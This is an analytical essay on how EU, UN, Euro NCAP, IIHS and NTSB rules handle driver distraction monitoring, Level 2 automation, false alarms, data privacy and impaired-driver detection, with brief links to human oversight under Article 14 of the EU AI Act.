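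The reviewer's false alarms would also rise from about 0.07 to 1.3 per 1,000 sound items. The benefit depends on planted errors looking like real ones, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what mistakes an AI system will make next. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work is used.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

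Article 14 also requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output." It doesn't require anyone to measure whether a particular overseer is paying attention, and it doesn't mention eye tracking, a minimum review time or tests with planted errors. A provider could try to meet the requirement through clear instructions and a well-designed interface.

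The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The second check gives another chance to catch a mistake, but it helps less if the two checks aren't independent. Two people who see the same convincing but false match may well both accept it, even if eye tracking shows that they looked carefully at the face.

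## What the law should require, and what the watching costs

The AI Act leaves providers to decide how to keep human overseers attentive, but EU vehicle law is more specific. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced that, since July 7, 2026, every new car and van in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. Newly designed models have needed one since July 2024. Owners of existing cars don't have to add one, according to the Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring. The United States has no equivalent rule, even for cars that steer themselves.

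### Where a driver may look under EU law

The European Commission set the limits in Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, under a broader law on vehicle safety. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car to warn a driver who looks too long at the lower part of the cabin, meaning anything below a plane that slopes down at 30 degrees from the driver's eyes. By default, this area excludes the windshield and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and places far to the side. The car must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The carmaker can add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that it has declared in advance.

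The longer limit applies in towns, where pedestrians and cyclists are most common. A car at 49 km/h covers about 82 meters in six seconds, while one at 50 km/h covers about 49 meters in 3.5 seconds.

The 30-degree plane also excludes many screens. A center screen 70 cm ahead of the driver's eyes and 30 cm below them is only about 23 degrees down. The driver could read messages on it for a minute and the car would not have to warn the driver, although the carmaker may choose to cover that screen.

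The rule has no limit on repeated short looks. It requires that a very brief look elsewhere not reset the timer, but the carmaker sets the threshold, which can be as low as 50 milliseconds. A 0.2-second look at the road, which was enough to reset Ford's timer in San Antonio, could therefore reset a timer that complies with EU law.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) objected to much of this while the rule was still a draft. It wanted warnings when drivers look at screens or phones, wherever these are, and when they turn toward the back of the car. Suppliers had told the council that turning toward the back was fairly easy to detect. It also called the longer limit in towns "incomprehensible." The final rule kept that limit and left out looks to the back. It includes the instrument cluster and the center screen among the places to test, but only where they are low enough in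 the cabin.

The European Commission defends its rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) by arguing that drivers and seating positions vary widely and the technology is still immature, so the requirements should be "realistic and attainable." Starting with the lower cabin also makes practical sense. Drivers rarely need to stare at their laps, so a warning for doing so is seldom wrong, and a tracker with an error of several degrees can still distinguish a lap from the road. Warnings for looking at mirrors and high screens would catch more distraction but also bother more drivers who are paying attention. The suppliers who told ETSC that stricter rules were feasible also hoped to sell the equipment.

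None of this justifies the six-second limit, because a camera records a driver's eyes at least as clearly at 40 km/h as at 60. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, and its work on them covers repeated short looks, mental distraction and turning to the rear.

### The gap for supervised automation

The distraction rule may not apply while a driver is supervising a Level 2 system. A carmaker can have the distraction warning switch off automatically whenever the Level 2 system is on, as long as it "contains an appropriate driver monitoring system." The annexes don't define "appropriate," so the quality of the check on these drivers depends on other rules and on the carmaker.

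The main regulation is UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems, adopted in 2024, which covers Level 2 automation. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged, and to escalate its warnings if they aren't. In 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that also provided for driver monitoring.

The EU's distraction rule is also spreading. In March 2026, governments at the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted 35 to 0 to adopt Regulation 183, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* describes as based on the EU rule. Each country in the agreement behind these regulations can decide whether to apply it. The United States isn't part of the agreement. A shared standard means carmakers don't have to design a different system for each market, but it could also make the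 EU's omissions harder to correct, since more governments would have to agree to a change.

### What a car has to do to pass

In the EU's test, at least one person sits in the driver's seat and looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, including each knee, the passenger footwell, the gear shifter and the center screen. The person looks at each place once at low speed and once at higher speed, on a track or in a simulation. Each look lasts until the car warns or is three seconds past the deadline for warning. If the car doesn't warn in time, the tester repeats the look up to twice, and the car fails if it misses all three.

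This procedure is good at finding blind spots. A system that never detects looks at the driver's left knee will fail. It is less good at finding a system that is merely unreliable. Suppose a system randomly misses one look in five, and the tester checks all 14 places at both speeds. The chance of missing the same look three times running is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the chance of passing the whole test is:

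(1 − 0.008)²⁸ ≈ 0.80

Four out of five such systems would pass. The Commission allows the repeats because interpreting human behavior always involves some uncertainty, and a tester may perform a look badly.

By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or mustache. The carmaker must separately submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, along with a list of its limitations. Laxton and colleagues had recommended roughly this division. The quality of the carmaker's evidence is very important, because the official test can't show that a system works badly for people with glasses.

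The test also assumes that the driver isn't trying to fool the system. The car must show a failure signal if something blocks the sensor for long, at least when no light reaches it, but the rule doesn't require a test with a fake face. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* links to the site's June 2026 report of drivers fooling Tesla's monitoring with a $10 doll head.

### Ratings that ask for more

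Carmakers want good star ratings from Euro NCAP, although it cannot keep a car off the market. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring: 15 for detecting distraction, including phone use, and 10 for detecting states such as sleep and impairment. The system must be on at the start of every trip, and a single quick press of a button must not turn it off.

Euro NCAP covers a much wider range of drivers than the EU's test. The system has to work for people aged 16 to 80, of all skin tones, from short women to tall men, with clear glasses, a face mask or a long beard. It may stop working if the driver wears very dark sunglasses, but it then has to notify the driver within ten seconds. In Euro NCAP's spot checks, the test driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, mask or pair of dark sunglasses.

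A car earns the points for a type of movement only if it detects looks at every listed place. For example, a car that detects long looks with a turned head at the footwell but not at the side window doesn't earn the points for that type. Detecting looks made mainly with the eyes earns separate points.

Only 7.5 of the 25 points are for warnings. The other 17.5 are for what the car does with the information, such as braking earlier for a distracted driver or stopping for an unresponsive one. Carmakers therefore have good reason to build systems that help drivers without constant warnings. Testers also drive every car on public roads and note any distraction alert that sounds while they are looking at the road. Euro NCAP may withhold points for a feature that drivers would have serious trouble accepting. It doesn't say how many false alarms are too many, so carmakers have to guess.

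For Level 2 systems, Euro NCAP has a separate grading. The Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and counts only the lower score:

assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

A car that drives very well but monitors its driver badly gets little credit for its driving. This addresses the problem that drivers may supervise a more capable car less attentively. The grading gives no points for checking the driver's hands if the car measures only force on the wheel, and none for a system name that includes "auto" or "pilot." It offers a bonus for locking a driver out of the system for the rest of the trip after three distractions in half an hour. A car that scores below half on monitoring its Level 2 driver loses all its driver monitoring points in the main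 star rating.

Oddly, the same protocol lets a car wait longer before warning the driver when the automation is on, up to 4.5 seconds instead of three. The car must return to the three-second limit in at least one kind of situation where the driver's attention is critical, such as complex traffic. This resembles Kircher and Ahlström's idea that the limit should depend on the situation. But the stopped Honda in San Antonio was on a straight, lit highway, which a car might well have classified as undemanding.

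In the United States, IIHS rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems. To get a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings, stop the car if the driver doesn't respond, and be unusable with automatic emergency braking switched off. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reports that none of the first 14 systems earned a good rating. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems marginal and 11 poor. IIHS still listed those results in 2026, though some are out of date. For example, the Tesla software was older than the December 2023 recall, as Automotive Fleet noted.

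The two systems with the best marks for driver monitoring were both Ford's, in the 2021–24 Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. One of them, BlueCruise, was rated acceptable for monitoring but poor overall, partly because of weak safeguards around its other safety features. A buyer who chose the car for its monitoring mark alone would still have got a system whose timer could be reset by a 0.2-second look.

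### Recommendations without a rule

The NTSB can investigate crashes and make recommendations, but it can't write rules for cars. In letters of April 14, 2026, it asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. The system would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to keep looks away short. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for Level 2 systems. BlueCruise let drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph over the speed limit, according to the NTSB's announcement of its findings.

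In 2020 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA develop a performance standard for driver monitoring and then require it. In 2026 it closed those recommendations as acceptably handled but replaced them with a new one, because there was still no standard. It classified the response to its 2017 requests for crash data from automated cars as "unacceptable action" and closed them.

NHTSA's own work is at an earlier stage, far from a requirement. In June 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed one-time experiment with a prototype that would combine gaze, heart rate, the car's position in its lane and the time to a possible collision, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown reported in Reason. Combining these measurements could help with the weaknesses of using gaze alone.

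The table compares the three sets of demands on the failures in the two BlueCruise crashes.

| | One long look away | Repeated short looks | Phone held in front of the road | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule | 3.5 or 6 s, lower cabin only | No limit | Not covered | Compulsory |
| Euro NCAP | 3 to 4 s | 10 s in 30, or an alternative | Partly covered | Rating |
| NTSB recommendation | Alerts timed to keep looks short | Warning required | Must be distinguished from the road | Not binding |

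Euro NCAP gives points for detecting a phone that blocks part of the windshield only if the phone is off to one side, and the Philadelphia driver may well have held hers in the central area. The NTSB's demand is the only one that clearly covers her case, but it is the hardest to meet. NHTSA could adopt the rule on short glances now, since cars already record the data it needs, and give carmakers more time to solve the phone problem.

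### False alarms and the off switch

The EU rule doesn't require a warning every time a driver changes the radio station or glances at a passenger, which is what critics fear, according to Brown. Looking at the radio would require a warning only if the radio was low in the cabin and the driver looked at it for at least 3.5 seconds. A passenger's face is usually too high and too far to the side to count. But Euro NCAP gives points for warning a driver who looks at a passenger's face for three to four seconds, so a car designed for a high rating could warn drivers for looking at a passenger, though only if they look for much longer than a glance.

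According to Carscoops, reviewers also complain that cars mistake normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness. Those alerts come from a separate drowsiness warning, which EU law also requires. Drivers probably don't distinguish between the two warnings, so a driver who has learned to ignore one may ignore the other.

The critics' best point, which they could make more of, is that the EU rule sets no maximum for false warnings. It says carmakers must minimize them, but the official test counts only missed warnings. Even a small rate of false alarms can mean that most warnings are false. A system that warned constantly could in principle pass for every look tested, though it would fail the requirement that it first judge the driver attentive for 15 seconds.

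Drivers who are fed up can turn the warnings off. EU law requires carmakers to let them disable the warnings, the whole system or both, until the next time they start the car. This limits how much stricter warnings can achieve. Suppose one car warns about 90 percent of dangerous looks, but 40 percent of its drivers switch it off. Another warns about 70 percent, and only 10 percent switch it off. If all drivers are equally distracted, the warnings cover:

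0.90 × 0.60 = 54 percent

0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percent

The more lenient car does better. The most distracted drivers would get the most warnings, so they might also be the most likely to disable them. That would make the lenient car's advantage larger.

Removing the off switch would stop drivers from disabling the system, but some would then get false warnings all day because of their glasses or the shape of their eyes. It seems fairer to make carmakers reduce false alarms first. A regulator could have a varied group of people drive each model normally for several hours, count the warnings they get while looking at the road, and publish the rates. The EU rule doesn't require carmakers to report how often false alarms occur in ordinary driving or how often drivers switch the system off, though these two figures would best show whether drivers can tolerate it.

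Defenders can point to the Commission's estimate that distraction causes 10 to 30 percent of road crashes in Europe. IIHS reported in August 2026 that US police usually fail to record drivers' phone use in crash reports, so official counts may well be too low. But a system that warns only about long looks at the lower cabin can address only some of those crashes.

Lawmakers expect the whole package of safety measures, including automatic emergency braking, to save 25,000 lives by 2038, according to ERTICO's *Safer cars, safer roads*. Carscoops attributes that figure to driver monitoring. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2023), the UK's Department for Transport considered the effect of the distraction warning hard to establish, and noted that the Commission had assessed the impact of the broader law but not of the detailed rules for the warning.

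### Who may keep the pictures

EU law restricts how the distraction warning may use the data it collects, though Brown calls the EU's new cars "efficient surveillance systems." The system must not identify the driver. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within what the law calls a "closed-loop system." The broader safety law also forbids giving third parties access to the data and requires immediate deletion after processing. The drowsiness warning has similar limits, according to a text published by the Austrian Parliament. The law does not specifically require infrared cameras, as the international fire and rescue association CTIF points out, although most carmakers use cameras to comply.

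A car that follows these rules keeps no video archive of its driver. It can work out from each image where the driver's eyes are pointing, then discard the image. The comparison with surveillance is fair in another respect, because the driver can't see whether the car is following the rules.

Enforcement is the weak point. Brown writes that it isn't clear how the authorities will enforce the data limits, and Carscoops reports privacy advocates' complaint that regulators haven't set up independent audits. The Commission's annexes partly support these criticisms. The body that tests a car must confirm that it meets all the technical requirements, including those on privacy. But the annexes describe in detail how to test a look at the driver's knee and give no procedure for checking where the data goes. The documents a carmaker must submit don't specifically include an account of where the data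 goes either.

Carscoops also relays a report that Volvo admitted processing real-time driver monitoring data on external cloud servers. Its source was a newsletter citing the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The story doesn't establish whether the data included images of faces or only information such as the number of warnings, or whether it came from the system the EU rule covers. An audit could answer those questions, unlike a carmaker's privacy statement.

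The limits also apply only to particular functions, and a carmaker may use the same camera for several. The Commission's wording forbids the distraction warning from identifying the driver, but not another feature, such as one that adjusts the seat. It is also unclear whether the limits cover the separate monitoring that replaces the distraction warning during Level 2 driving. General EU data protection law still applies to these uses, but it lacks the same flat ban on sharing. It would be simpler to apply the strict limits to the camera and everything derived from its images, with exceptions for features the driver chooses to turn on.

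### Records after a crash, and at work

Deleting all the data immediately protects drivers, but it can also protect carmakers by removing evidence of flaws in their systems. Under a strict reading of the EU's deletion rule, a European investigator might not have had the kind of gaze record that exposed the flaw in Ford's timer.

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require that Level 2 cars record whether the automation was on, which alerts the driver got, and any faults in the monitoring. Such a record is much less intrusive than video, but the minimum list doesn't include gaze. In San Antonio, the record would have shown the two chimes but not the short glances that followed, which were the best evidence against the timer.

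A reasonable compromise would be to keep about the last 30 seconds of gaze zones in temporary memory, overwrite them continuously, and save them only if there is a crash. That would be long enough to test Euro NCAP's cumulative rule, whereas five seconds would be too short. The record would contain entries such as "center screen, 1.6 seconds" and would not need a picture of the driver. Drivers would still have reason to object, because prosecutors and insurers could use the record against them. The law could limit who gets access and require that the driver get a copy, so that a carmaker couldn't defend itself by using the record to blame the driver while withholding it from them.

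Workers have less protection because the closed-loop rule applies to a car's built-in distraction warning, not to a camera that an employer installs in a truck or test car. The system that Uber adopted after the Tempe crash sent reports to a supervisor, which a closed-loop system would not do. There is a good case for such reports when the employee is supervising a dangerous machine on a public road, as Uber's unwatched footage showed.

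The case is weaker for keeping a record of every glance indefinitely and using it in performance reviews. A tracker that works badly with one employee's glasses would make that person look inattentive, and employees who expect discipline for each alert have a reason to learn how to avoid alerts without watching the system. An employer could instead have the tracker alert the worker first and report only repeated or very long lapses, let the worker see and challenge the record, and delete all other tracking data. The employer should also examine whether working conditions contribute to the lapses, since a shift is probably too long if most operators start looking away in its third hour.

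### Should the car refuse to drive?

The sharpest dispute in the United States is over detecting impaired drivers. A law passed in 2021 requires NHTSA to write a rule under which new cars must passively detect impaired driving, excessive blood alcohol, or both, and then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation." The law doesn't specify the technology, as Malwarebytes' *Your next car could be watching your face* explains, but many people expect it to include cameras. NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline and now aims to finish the rule by 2027. Carmakers would then get time to comply, so new American cars won't need the technology that year, despite what some coverage implies.

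Brown calls the requirement a "kill switch" and thinks drivers probably won't be able to disable it. Her description fits a system that stops the car from starting, but the law also permits one that only limits the car, for example by capping its speed. The EU is more cautious. It requires a standard interface that makes it easier to fit an alcohol interlock, a device that blocks the engine until the driver passes a breath test, but not the interlock itself (European Union, 2022).

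Supporters have a strong argument, because warnings do little for people too drunk to judge their own driving. In its 2026 letters, the NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that all new vehicles be able to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. A system that detected the Philadelphia driver's impairment might have kept her off the highway, which a limit on looking away could not have done.

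Wrongly stopping a sober driver does far more harm than sounding an unnecessary chime. If a car correctly passes 99.9 percent of sober trips, someone who makes 1,000 of them a year would still be wrongly stopped about once a year, and could be stranded at night or unable to reach a hospital. At 99.99 percent, it would happen to that person about once in ten years, but across millions of cars it would still happen to many people every day. The errors would also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with drooping eyelids or a medical condition that affects their eye movements.

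A camera system may also need time to assess a driver. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs, and lets a system learn for up to ten minutes at 50 km/h or more before it has to work. A system that needs this learning period can't prevent a drunk driver from setting off. It could make the emergency braking more sensitive once it detects signs of impairment, which would do little harm if the driver was sober. Before allowing a system to keep a car from moving at all, a regulator should require much stronger evidence, such as a direct measurement of alcohol, and a quick way for sober drivers to prove that they are sober.
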